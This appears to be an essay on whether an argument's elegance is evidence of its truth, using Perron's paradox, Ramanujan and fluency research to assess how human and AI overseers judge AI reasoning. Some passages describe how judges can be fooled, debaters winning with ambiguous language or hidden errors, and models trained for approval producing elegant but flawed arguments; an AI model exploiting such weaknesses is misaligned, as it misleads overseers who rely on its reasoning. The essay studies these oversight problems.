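# Elegant but wrong arguments and the oversight of AI reasoning

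## Elegance, correctness and completeness in an argument

Mathematicians and philosophers praise an argument as elegant when it reaches a substantial conclusion clearly and in few steps, usually through a single idea. People have long asked whether an argument's elegance is a reason to believe it. The question has become practical in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), because supervisors, whether people or other AI systems, often have to accept or reject reasoning that they cannot check in full.

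### Perron's argument

A short argument appears to prove that 1 is the largest positive integer. Let N be the largest positive integer. If N were greater than 1, its square would be larger than N, so N would not be the largest. Therefore, N is 1.

The conclusion is absurd, yet each step follows. Multiplying an integer greater than 1 by itself gives a larger integer, and a number with a larger one above it cannot be the largest. The error is the opening assumption that a largest positive integer exists. None does, since adding 1 to any candidate gives a larger number. *Existence Proofs*, a section of an online mathematics text, explains that the argument establishes only that if a largest positive integer exists, then it is 1. That conditional is true, but its "if" part is false. A false assumption supports any conclusion, including the opposite one that N cannot be 1, because 2 is larger.

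The argument is named after Oskar Perron, a German mathematician whose *Zur Existenzfrage eines Maximums oder Minimums* (1913) addressed whether maxima and minima exist. Liberzon, in a textbook on optimal control (the mathematics of steering a system to minimize a chosen quantity), treats it as a correct derivation of a necessary condition: the largest integer, if one exists, must equal 1. A necessary condition narrows the field of candidates but cannot show that any of them is a solution, and Liberzon warns that it may be useless or even misleading until someone proves that a solution exists.

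Liberzon's other examples are harder to dismiss. Suppose a point has to travel from 0 to 1 along a line as quickly as possible, at any speed below 1. Every travel time longer than 1 is achievable and a time of exactly 1 is not, so there is no quickest trip. A quickest trip does exist if the speed can also equal 1, but a reader who met the phrase "consider the quickest trip" in the middle of a long proof would have little reason to check whether it can. The website Futility Closet's *Perron's Paradox* (2009) quotes the mathematician Laurence Chisholm Young, who called the implications "devastating". Young argued that since the beginnings of algebra, people have made the same assumption, that a solution exists, every time they have started a problem by letting x be the quantity they want.

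A reader can judge an argument by whether its conclusion is true, whether it is valid (the conclusion follows from the premises), and whether it is complete (it includes every step and assumption the conclusion needs). Perron's argument has a false conclusion. It is also incomplete, because it never states the premise that a largest integer exists, but it becomes valid if the reader adds that premise.

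The nineteenth-century geometer Jakob Steiner gave an argument of the same shape for a true conclusion. Blåsjö (2005) tells the history of the problem, which is to find the closed curve of a given length that encloses the largest area. Steiner described a procedure that turns any curve other than a circle into one of the same length with a larger area. So if a best curve exists, it must be the circle. Steiner did not show that one exists, just as squaring every integer above 1 does not show that there is a largest integer. The circle is the answer, and later mathematicians supplied the missing proof. An argument with this omission can therefore reach a true conclusion or an absurd one, and its other steps look equally good in both cases.

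A true conclusion can also come from an invalid step. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, but the same step turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong.

Completeness is worth distinguishing from validity because the two are checked differently, although a strict logician might object that an argument with a missing premise is simply invalid as written. A reader can test validity by checking whether each line follows, but testing completeness means thinking of something that is not on the page. A careful reader can therefore accept every line of Perron's argument and still miss what is wrong with it.

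### Economy, unity and polish

Elegance is the appeal of an argument that does much with little. Its three parts are economy (the argument takes few steps), unity (it relies on one idea) and polish (it is presented smoothly). Perron's argument has plenty of each. It takes a few short sentences, relies entirely on squaring, and reads smoothly. However, some of its economy comes from omitting the premise that a largest positive integer exists. Stating that premise would make the argument complete and slightly longer, but it would no longer fool anyone.

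*Reflecting on beauty* (Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović, 2024) draws the boundaries differently, reserving "elegance" for how a proof proceeds. It follows the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, for whom elegance concerned the presentation of mathematics and only tangentially its content. It contrasts elegance with the depth of a proof that shows why a theorem holds and uses general ideas that also apply elsewhere. Unity can fall on either side of this distinction, because the one idea behind a proof may be a neat trick or something deeper.

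Their paired proofs show that a proof can have one part of elegance without another. One pair consists of two correct proofs of the law that if p implies q, and p is true, then q is true. The axiomatic proof picks three suitable axioms and applies a single rule of inference twice. The natural-deduction proof supposes that the "if" part holds, takes from it both "p implies q" and "p", combines them to get q, and concludes that the supposition implies q. The axiomatic proof is shorter in inferences, with two compared to four, but its lines are long strings of symbols, and a reader cannot see why anyone would choose those axioms. The natural-deduction proof follows the ordinary meaning of "if", and Jevtić and colleagues judge it deeper, and elegant as well. Economy therefore depends on whether one counts steps or symbols, and a proof can have few steps without a visible idea connecting them.

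A picture proof of Pythagoras's theorem shows how an argument's polish can be separated from its correctness and completeness. Two drawings show the same large square with four copies of a right-angled triangle inside it. In the first, the uncovered space is the square on the longest side, c². In the second, the triangles have been moved, and the uncovered space is the squares on the two shorter sides, a² and b². Moving the triangles does not change the uncovered area, so c² = a² + b². Jevtić and colleagues trace much of the proof's appeal to the pictures, which they liken to abstract art, and find that an effective argument remains once that appeal is set aside. However, the drawings don't explain why the tilted figure in the middle of the first one is a square. It is a square because the two smaller angles of a right-angled triangle add up to a right angle. This gap is harmless and a schoolchild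 can fill it, but the pictures would be just as pleasing if nobody could.

Jevtić and colleagues also discuss the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. If the primes formed a finite list, multiplying them all together and adding 1 would give a number that no prime on the list divides. Some prime would then be missing from the list, which is a contradiction. Like Perron's argument, this proof starts by supposing that something exists when it does not. Here, though, the supposition is explicit and is rejected because it leads to a contradiction. The two arguments are about equally short and each relies on one simple operation, so economy and unity would not help a reader tell them apart.

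The parts of elegance can vary separately, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Shortening a proof changes its economy, for example. An experimenter who instead rewrites the proof in smoother prose changes its polish, and may learn nothing about how readers respond to a single governing idea.

Fluency is how easily a reader processes a text or idea, together with the feeling of ease this gives. It describes the reader's experience more than the argument itself. Elegant arguments are often fluent, but a proof that delights a specialist may be hard for a newcomer to follow. Jevtić and colleagues stress that people need prior knowledge to recognise mathematical beauty at all. A familiar slogan is also easy to process, but it need not achieve much with little, as an elegant argument does, or achieve anything at all.

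### Overseers and their errors

The overseer, or judge, is the person or AI system that decides whether to accept an AI system's argument. It might be a paid rater comparing two answers, a programmer reading a proposed code change, or a model that scores another model's work. Overseers lack the time and knowledge to check everything, so an argument's elegance can influence their decisions. Checking is harder still because AI systems produce code and arguments quickly, in bulk, and often in fields where the overseer is not an expert.

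The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has included this problem in a research agenda for outside researchers. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* states that the agenda's overall aims are to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security and to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The agenda's funding programme, the Alignment Project, has 60 projects in its first cohort and £27 million in total funding, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

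UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the part of its agenda that concerns human judges, considers a model that produces text, code or actions. Each output is good or bad, and somebody could in theory establish which, even if nobody can tell immediately. Human raters say which outputs they prefer, perhaps with help from other AI systems, but the model knows more about the task than the raters or their assistants do. The agenda gives the example of a judge who only reads a program and may be unable to tell whether it will run or what it will do. It adds that people who audit AI systems for rare failures find it hard to keep paying attention because nearly everything they see is fine.

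Developers also use such judgements to train the model. The model produces several answers, raters mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. Often a separate model first learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the developer uses its scores in place of new human ratings. Training for approval means training a model to produce what judges rate highly, whether the judges are people or other models.

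UK AISI lists several sources of error in these judgements, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and flaws in reasoning. It is concerned with systematic error. Purely random mistakes would tend to cancel over many comparisons, but a shared preference for crisp prose biases every comparison in the same direction, and training can then make the prose crisper whether or not the reasoning improves. UK AISI proposes to study remedies such as giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's verdicts, letting raters discuss a case first, and letting them question the model.

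Non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features of a message, such as its tone, confidence or crispness. In one item on the list, UK AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. This is a more hopeful view of surface features than Perron's argument would encourage. UK AISI leaves the question open, and the answer may well differ between a human expert whose manner reflects years of practice and a model whose developer trained it on raters' preferences.

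"Scalable oversight" refers to methods of rewarding the right behaviour on tasks that people cannot efficiently judge. These methods generally replace a hard judgement with easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that each system will expose flaws in the other's argument, but UK AISI notes early human studies in which debaters could win with ambiguous language or well-hidden errors. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

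An overseer can err by accepting a flawed argument (false acceptance) or by rejecting a sound and complete one (wrong rejection), where "sound" means valid with true premises. Suppose an overseer sees 100 arguments, of which 20 are flawed. Accepting everything produces 20 false acceptances and no wrong rejections, which is 80 per cent accurate even though no flawed argument is caught. Rejecting everything produces 80 wrong rejections and no false acceptances. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Which error matters more depends on the task. Someone approving software for a power station should tolerate many wrong rejections to avoid one false acceptance, while someone collecting ideas for further study should not.

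Accepting Steiner's argument as a finished proof would count as a false acceptance, even though the circle is the right answer. An overseer who cares only about the answer is not harmed in this case. But when a model is trained for approval, accepting the argument also rewards the model for leaving out the existence proof, and the next argument with that gap may reach a false conclusion, as Perron's does.

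An overseer who cannot fully check an argument has to decide how much weight to give its elegance. The right weight depends on whether, among the arguments that reach the overseer, sound ones are elegant more often than flawed ones. One view is that they are, so elegance is evidence of truth. A second view is that elegant arguments appeal mostly because they are easy to read, and that people mistake this ease for truth and would feel it just as strongly if the argument were wrong. A third view is that elegance can be informative when nobody selected the argument for its appeal, but not when training or competition has favoured whatever judges like.

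## The view that elegance is evidence of truth

Many mathematicians and physicists have held that beauty and truth go together. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy (1940) compared mathematicians to painters and poets because all of them make patterns whose parts must fit together harmoniously. He called beauty the "first test" and saw "no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". The German mathematician Hermann Weyl said that he tried to unite truth and beauty in his work, but that when he had to pick one, "I usually chose the beautiful". Blåsjö (2018) opens *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty* with that remark and reports that mathematicians agree with it while philosophers are appalled.

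The physicist Paul Dirac (1963), in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, thought it "more important to have beauty in one's equations" than to have them fit experiment. He based this on a story Erwin Schrödinger had told him. Schrödinger's first equation for the electron, which took account of relativity, gave wrong results for the hydrogen atom, and he dropped the work for some months. He then published a rougher version without relativity, which fitted the experimental results. The first equation had failed because nobody yet knew that electrons have spin, and Dirac believed that a more confident Schrödinger would have published it anyway. The story also gives a reason to be wary of beauty, since the experiment was right and the beautiful equation did leave out spin.

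Srivastava restated the view in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), after AI systems had settled the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Srivastava calls beauty "one of the most reliable signals" that mathematicians have found the right way to see something. The main example comes from algebra. Students learn that m copies of an algebra can match n copies only if m equals n. In 1962 William Leavitt built algebras that break this rule, so that a single copy matches n copies. About four decades later, algebraists recognised them as the simplest members of a large family. Every diagram of dots and arrows has its own algebra in this family, and a reader can work out many of the algebra's properties from the diagram. Srivastava grants that this later work is needed to understand Leavitt's theorem but not to certify it. Algebraists found the beauty decades after the proof, which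 did not depend on it.

These writers make different claims. Hardy wrote about which mathematics deserves to last, and Weyl's remark makes sense only if truth and beauty sometimes conflict. Srivastava mostly discusses understanding, though the paper also recommends "respect for beauty as a guide to truth". An overseer needs the more specific claim that, among arguments nobody has fully checked, the elegant ones are right more often.

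Suppose 80 of 100 arguments are sound and 20 are flawed, and that 60 per cent of the sound ones are elegant but only 30 per cent of the flawed ones are. Then 54 arguments are elegant and 48 of those are sound, so an elegant argument is sound about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for all arguments. If the two percentages for elegance were equal, elegance would not be evidence of soundness. Even when they differ this much, an overseer who rejected every inelegant argument would reject 32 sound ones to catch 14 flawed ones. Defenders of the view have four reasons for expecting the percentages to differ.

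### Fewer steps, fewer errors

A shorter proof has fewer steps that could be wrong. If each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps of a proof are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, a 10-step proof is right with probability about 0.90 and a 100-step proof with probability about 0.37.

Greek mathematicians had a related reason for wanting short proofs. The philosopher McAllister explains in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof* that they expected a reader to be able to grasp a proof "in a single act of mental apprehension". They doubted that anyone could vouch for every step without holding all the steps in mind together. McAllister thinks mathematicians' taste for brevity and simplicity comes largely from their familiarity with such proofs.

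But the formula uses the number of steps an argument needs, and a reader sees only the steps its author wrote down. If each step of a 100-step proof has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, the probability that every step is right is 0.37, even if the author writes down only ten of them. A reader who checks those ten perfectly raises the probability only to about 0.40, because the other ninety remain unchecked. Merging steps may not help either. If the author merges the hundred steps into ten large ones that each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, the probability that all ten are right is 0.35, slightly lower than for the original hundred.

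Hardy met a case of this when Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught clerk in Madras who became one of the great mathematicians of the century, sent him an outline of an argument about prime numbers. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, Hardy went through it inference by inference. Ramanujan had stated one true result without proof, and another inference followed from no theorem Hardy knew. Hardy called the argument remarkable and ingenious, but he was not surprised that, "with all these gaps in the proof", its result was wrong.

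Srivastava anticipates the problem, writing that Euclid's proof about the primes is short "not because it skips steps" but because it divides the problem in the right place. An overseer needs to know which of these reasons explains an argument's brevity, but can't tell from the brevity alone. Someone has to look for missing steps, and trusting elegance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Good checking also shrinks the advantage of a short proof. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the failure rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the 100-step proof becomes as reliable as the unchecked 10-step one. Brevity is therefore most useful as evidence when the overseer knows that an argument is complete but cannot check its steps.

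### Taste as a record of past success

McAllister offers a different reason to trust a sense of beauty. He proposes that scientists value a property of theories roughly in proportion to how successful theories with that property have been so far, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. If theories with a certain kind of symmetry keep working, physicists come to find that symmetry beautiful. A trained sense of beauty would then summarize the field's experience, and it would be reasonable to consult it about a new case that resembles the old ones.

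McAllister's main example also shows where this fails. From Newton's time to the end of the nineteenth century, successful physical theories let people picture what was happening, and physicists came to prize this. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg published matrix mechanics, a successful theory of subatomic particles that offered no picture. Many physicists found it repulsive and welcomed Schrödinger's wave mechanics as far more attractive, partly because it seemed to show particles as packets of waves. The two theories made the same predictions, and further experiments ruled out the wave-packet picture. By the 1960s physicists had stopped demanding pictures, and some had begun to call quantum theory beautiful.

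So taste lagged behind the evidence for decades, and meanwhile it favoured the part of wave mechanics that was wrong. McAllister conjectures that mathematical taste develops in the same way. For example, mathematicians at first recoiled from negative and imaginary numbers, then came to admire them as they proved useful. An overseer who relied on such taste would do worst with new kinds of argument, where overseers most need help.

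A property also isn't evidence of truth just because many successful theories have had it. If failed theories were symmetrical just as often as successful ones, symmetry would not help anyone tell them apart. Scientists remember successful theories much better than abandoned ones, so they may well come to value properties that both kinds share.

Blåsjö doubts that the aesthetic induction happens at all. Ptolemy's astronomy succeeded for centuries using the equant, a device that made a planet's motion uniform around a point other than the centre of its circle. On McAllister's account, astronomers should have grown fond of the equant, yet Copernicus objected to it. Einstein likewise disliked absolute space despite the success of Newtonian physics. Blåsjö adds that the physicists who disliked quantum theory and those who later praised it were mostly different people and may have been responding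 to different features of it.

If Blåsjö is right, taste does not reflect past success, so this reason for trusting it fails. Copernicus and Einstein could be cited to show that taste anticipates the evidence, which would be a stronger reason to trust it, but their record is mixed. Relativity did away with absolute space, whereas Copernicus wanted uniform circular motion and the planets turned out to move in ellipses.

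### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain the evidence. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most likely to be correct, and the loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but provides almost no understanding. Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Lovely explanations cover more kinds of phenomena, make precise claims, describe a mechanism, unify things that looked unrelated, or simplify the overall picture. The last two are similar to unity and economy in an argument.

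Lipton's best case is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital. Nearly all the women who fell ill were in one of two maternity wards, which explanations such as bad air over the district could not account for. Semmelweis noticed that medical students came to that ward straight from performing autopsies and did not examine women in the other. The idea that the students carried an infection explained the difference between the wards, and also why fewer women fell ill after he had the students disinfect their hands. The explanation was lovely because it accounted for so much of the evidence, including the result of a deliberate test. An elegant argument without such a test has much less support.

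Lipton's thesis is mainly about how scientists make judgements, and he is careful about inferring truth from those judgements. He notes that if scientists choose hypotheses for their loveliness, the hypotheses they judge likely will be lovely even if loveliness has no connection with truth. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes a bolder statement from Lipton's 2004 book, that the explanation offering the deepest understanding "is the explanation that is likeliest to be true".

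Lipton raises an objection to his own view: "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He answers that the worry may be an overreaction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no method of learning from experience can be justified without circularity, so the success of any other method would be just as mysterious. A complete sceptic therefore has no more reason to doubt loveliness than its rivals. But this answer doesn't much help an overseer who already trusts experiments and step-by-step checking and wants to know whether loveliness adds anything to them. Lipton finds the attempts to justify induction or scientific realism in this way unpromising, and bases his case on how well the model describes scientific practice.

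Johannes Kepler proposed an elegant but mistaken explanation for the relative sizes of the planets' orbits, in which the five regular solids fit between the orbits. Astronomers now regard those sizes as accidents of the solar system's history. Butterfield (2019) mentions the case in *Lost in Math?*, a review of a book in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that the pursuit of mathematical beauty has led physics astray.

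Hossenfelder criticizes supersymmetry, a proposed family of symmetries that exchange the two basic classes of particle. Physicists had hoped to see signs of it at the energies the Large Hadron Collider reached, but did not. She also criticizes naturalness, the expectation that a basic quantity should not depend on a delicate coincidence. In current theory, the mass of the Higgs boson is the difference between two far larger numbers that agree in their first fourteen digits. Many physicists took this as a sign that the theory was incomplete, and supersymmetry was one way to complete it. Hossenfelder also objects to the multiverse, the proposal that our universe is one of many. She thinks all three were wrong turns with the same motive.

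Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, finds much of this persuasive but thinks Hossenfelder portrays physicists as more naive than they are. In his view, those who appeal to beauty treat it only as a fallible rule of thumb shaped by history. He adds that supersymmetry may be worth studying as a tool for understanding quantum theories even if it does not describe nature. He also says that string theorists today mostly defend their theory on technical grounds and admit that it is complicated.

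This is a fair defence of many physicists, but less so of Dirac. According to McAllister, he tended to accept theories with beautiful equations and reject the others. The defence also offers little to an overseer who wants to treat elegance as evidence of truth, since Butterfield accepts that judgements of beauty have no secure connection with a theory's truth. A rule of thumb for choosing what to work on can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time, because experiments will eventually weed out the failures. An overseer deciding whether to accept an argument may have no later experiment to rely on.

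### Formulas that nobody could have invented

Ramanujan first wrote to Hardy in January 1913. His letters contained the bare statements of about 120 theorems. Three of them, on continued fractions, defeated Hardy completely. One says that the endless fraction

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …)))

equals

(√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, recalled concluding that the three formulas must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether the unknown writer might be a fraud, but decided that great mathematicians are "commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

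Hardy was reasoning from a sign that is hard to fake. He considered whether such formulas were more likely to have come from someone who had found a truth or from someone who had not, and the second seemed almost impossible. He was right, and other mathematicians later proved all three. Such a formula is hard to fake partly because anyone can test it with arithmetic. Both sides of the one above come to about 0.99814, and an invented right-hand side would almost certainly give a different number.

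The difficulty, depth and strangeness of Ramanujan's work impressed Hardy more than its elegance. He wrote elsewhere that it lacked the simplicity of the very greatest mathematics and "would be greater if it were less strange". Anyone who applies his inference to elegance has to show that elegance is also hard to fake.

Elegance was an imperfect sign of truth even in Ramanujan's work. Hardy printed fifteen of Ramanujan's theorems as a fairly representative sample. Thirteen held up, one was misleading and one was false. The false one claimed that the coefficient in a certain series was the nearest whole number to a short expression. The expression was a real approximation, though a worse one than Ramanujan believed, and it led to the two men's joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. Since a beautiful but false statement can lead to valuable work, the example gives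 some support to using beauty as a guide to research, but not as a reason to accept a statement as true.

Ramanujan's errors were also concentrated in one subject, so his formulas deserved different amounts of trust in different fields. In his obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, Hardy (1921) judged the early work on primes "definitely wrong", with false results as well as invalid proofs. Yet in his letter to Ramanujan, Hardy had seen no reason to doubt the results on continued fractions.

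Everyone's intuition is unreliable in the theory of primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss and others thought it highly probable that a certain integral always overestimates the number of primes below x, at least when x is large. Every available count, up to a thousand million, agreed with this. In 1912 J. E. Littlewood proved that the integral switches to an underestimate infinitely often as x grows. Hardy remarked that the evidence, common sense and even an imagination as powerful as Gauss's had all led to the wrong answer. Mathematicians can easily arrive at plausible but false statements about primes, so plausibility is weak evidence that such a statement is true.

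Hardy's inference thus depends on the author and the field as much as on the formula. It works when sound work can produce the kind of elegance in question and unsound work hardly ever can. An exact identity between two unlikely-looking expressions meets that condition, but a short, smooth argument built on one idea often does not. Perron's argument, for example, takes three sentences, and a schoolchild could have written it. Srivastava warns that machines now generate arguments "that merely sound right", and a model trained for approval may produce elegance more easily than correctness.

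## The view that elegance is ease of reading mistaken for truth

Ramanujan's formulas were hard to fake, but the pleasure of reading an elegant argument may be much easier to produce. Psychologists have evidence that people like things and believe statements partly because they are easy to take in, and that people seldom notice where the ease came from. If readers like elegant arguments for the same reason, they would like them just as much when the arguments are wrong, and an overseer could learn nothing from that liking about whether an argument is right.

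### From ease to beauty and truth

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that the more easily people can process an object, the more they like it. Their theory has four assumptions. Objects differ in how easy they are to process, and symmetry, clarity, sharp contrast and repetition make them easier. Easy processing feels pleasant. People use this pleasure to judge the object, taking it for a response to the object itself. The pleasure affects their judgment most when the ease is surprising and its source unknown, and little when they attribute the pleasure to something irrelevant.

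In one experiment, participants saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline that appeared too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, participants recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, facial sensors picked up more activity in the muscle used in smiling within three seconds of an easy picture, before participants had judged it.

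A third experiment separated the effect of ease from the effect of pleasure. The experimenters played strange background music while participants rated pictures, some of which followed a related word that made them easier to process. The preference for the easier pictures disappeared among participants told that the music might affect their feelings, but not among those told that it might affect how readily things came to mind. Reber and colleagues concluded that people base their liking on the pleasure, and only indirectly on the ease.

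The feeling that a text is easy to read may also influence belief. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, lists what people consider when they evaluate a claim: whether it fits what they know, whether it is consistent, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it, and whether its source is credible. They can answer each question by examining the details or by noticing how smoothly their thoughts flow. The shortcut is often reasonable, because a text that contradicts itself is harder to follow. But a text is also harder to follow when the reader is tired or the light is poor, and the difficulty feels much the same. People interpret this feeling according to the question they have in mind. In one experiment, people who read instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to be harder. In another, which Schwarz describes in the essay *on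 judgments of truth & beauty*, people who read about an electronic gadget in a hard-to-read font thought the gadget more innovative.

Ease alone cannot explain elegance, since a single line is easier to process than a pattern and people usually prefer the pattern. Reber and colleagues answer that the pleasure is greatest when something looks difficult and turns out to be easy. Elegant proofs fit this description well. A reader may expect a proof that there are infinitely many primes to be long, but Euclid's takes only a few lines. The theory also allows for differences between experts and novices. People with art training prefer more complex and less symmetrical designs than other people do, perhaps partly because practice has made such designs easier for them to process. If so, experts also respond to ease, but they find different things easy.

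Reber and colleagues apply the theory to scientists who trust beauty, and explain the story behind Weyl's remark about choosing the beautiful over the true. Weyl had become convinced that his gauge theory of gravitation was false, but kept it because it was so beautiful. Physicists later built its central idea into quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles. Reber and colleagues caution that as many beautiful theories may have turned out to be wrong as right.

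Twenty years later, one of the theory's founders revised it. In *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) acknowledge serious empirical and conceptual challenges to the original version. They now hold that ease depends on what people expect and what they are trying to do, and that people sometimes value difficulty. For example, participants found androgynous faces easy to process and likeable when they only had to detect a face, but hard to process and less likeable when they had to sort faces as male or female. The ease of an argument may also depend on what the reader is trying to do. Perron's argument is easy for a reader checking whether each line follows from the one before, but harder for a reader looking for what it assumes.

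### Clarity as a signal to stop

Nobody can investigate every question fully, so people need a rough way of deciding when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen proposes that they keep thinking while they are confused and feel able to stop once they have a feeling of clarity, the sense that they have understood. Anything that produces this feeling without the understanding can therefore end an inquiry before the person has found the flaw in an argument.

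This matters more for completeness than for correctness, because a missing premise is not on the page. Readers have to keep thinking after the last line to find it, and they have no reason to do so if everything seems clear. Perron's argument is unlikely to mislead readers this way, because its conclusion is so absurd that they go back to look for the mistake. Steiner's argument gives them no such reason to go back, because its conclusion, the circle, is correct.

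Nguyen also explains how someone could fake clarity. People who understand a subject can sort things into categories, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator can offer a system of thought that makes all of this feel easy. Because the system need not be accurate, the manipulator has an advantage over honest competitors. Nguyen's main example is the conspiracy theory, which can explain every event as the work of the same hostile forces. Such a theory has much of what Lipton calls loveliness, since it covers many kinds of events and unifies things that looked unrelated.

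Nguyen's other example, the Human Development Index, involves no deceit. It expresses a country's quality of life as a single number. Administrators often have good reasons for wanting such figures, but a simple figure can discourage people from asking what it leaves out.

The philosopher J. D. Trout goes further and thinks that, because this feeling is unreliable, scientists should largely ignore it and judge explanations by prediction and testing. Nguyen replies that this may suit a community that can work on a question for generations, but not a person who has to decide today. Overseers are somewhere in between. A rater with fifty outputs to read needs shortcuts, but the rater's employer can decide in advance what raters must check before stopping.

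Nguyen's claim about when people stop thinking is a hypothesis. Nguyen shows that it would explain findings from psychology, sociology and history together, but grants that this only makes it plausible. Relying on that unity is awkward here, because unity is part of what makes an argument elegant. In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) goes further and argues that a clear experience can sometimes compel belief despite counterevidence.

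### Print contrast and repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the statements true more often when the colour was easy to see.

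The effect in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was very small. Psychologists often express an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) gives a d of only 0.13 for the experiment. Results from later experiments on contrast vary widely. One produced a d of 0.51, and another, by the psychologist Christian Unkelbach, produced values from 1.09 to 1.65.

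The newest test, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), reports two online studies, one of them preregistered, with its plans fixed publicly beforehand. They followed an earlier experiment in which a sudden switch from faint to clear print had made statements more believable. Participants read the clear statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements true more often, with or without a sudden switch. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

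Repetition has a firmer effect. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before, and the usual explanation is that repetition makes it easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the average effect was 0.37 on a scale similar to d (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The results varied a great deal between studies.

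Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, tested whether a pleasant feeling contributes to this effect. They told some participants, falsely, that hidden images between the statements might influence their mood. Repetition influenced these participants less, as one would expect if they attributed the pleasant feeling to the images. In both experiments, repetition had more influence on people with a strong need for closure, who prefer quick and unambiguous answers. This fits Nguyen's account of clarity, although earlier research had found no such link.

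The theory also implies that whatever makes a statement look attractive should make it more believable. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) tested this by varying both contrast and repetition. Participants first read 28 trivia statements. They then saw paraphrases of those statements mixed with new ones, in high or low contrast, and rated either how true or how pretty each one was on a six-point scale. Because the repeated statements were paraphrased, their content was familiar but their appearance was not. In the first experiment, 264 people each gave one kind of rating throughout. In the second, 102 people gave both kinds and learned which one to give only after each statement had disappeared.

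| Rating | Experiment | High contrast / low contrast | Repeated content / new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | First | 4.36 / 4.26 | 4.52 / 4.09 |
| Truth | Second | 4.32 / 4.08 | 4.61 / 3.79 |
| Beauty | First | 4.44 / 3.44 | no reliable difference |
| Beauty | Second | 4.10 / 2.82 | 3.54 / 3.38 |

Contrast mostly changed how pretty the statements looked, while repetition mostly changed how true they seemed. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and rely on the kind that seems relevant to the question. This counts against the idea that people interpret the same feeling as both beauty and truth.

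A reviewer objected to such comparisons in the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. The reviewer argued that contrast may affect belief less than repetition does only because the experimenters' change in contrast made less difference to how easy the text felt. Experimenters would have to match the two kinds of ease before comparing them. This objection is fair for experiments that measure only belief, but it is weaker against Vogel and colleagues, because their change in contrast was strong enough to shift beauty ratings by at least a point.

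For an overseer, these results suggest that a page's appearance matters little and that familiar content matters more. But neither contrast nor repetition is part of elegance, since repeating a statement doesn't make it more economical or unified.

### Symmetric sums

In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) showed people additions with patterns of dots in place of numerals and asked them to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. The patterns were symmetrical in some additions but not in others.

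Participants accepted the symmetrical additions more often, whether or not these were correct. If symmetry had merely helped them count or estimate, they would have accepted more of the correct additions and rejected more of the incorrect ones.

Such a bias would make an overseer accept more flawed arguments and reject fewer sound ones. Suppose the bias raises the acceptance rate by ten percentage points for both. Among 80 sound and 20 flawed arguments, the overseer would then accept eight more sound ones and two more flawed ones. Its overall accuracy would rise, even though it would be no better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones and would let more errors through.

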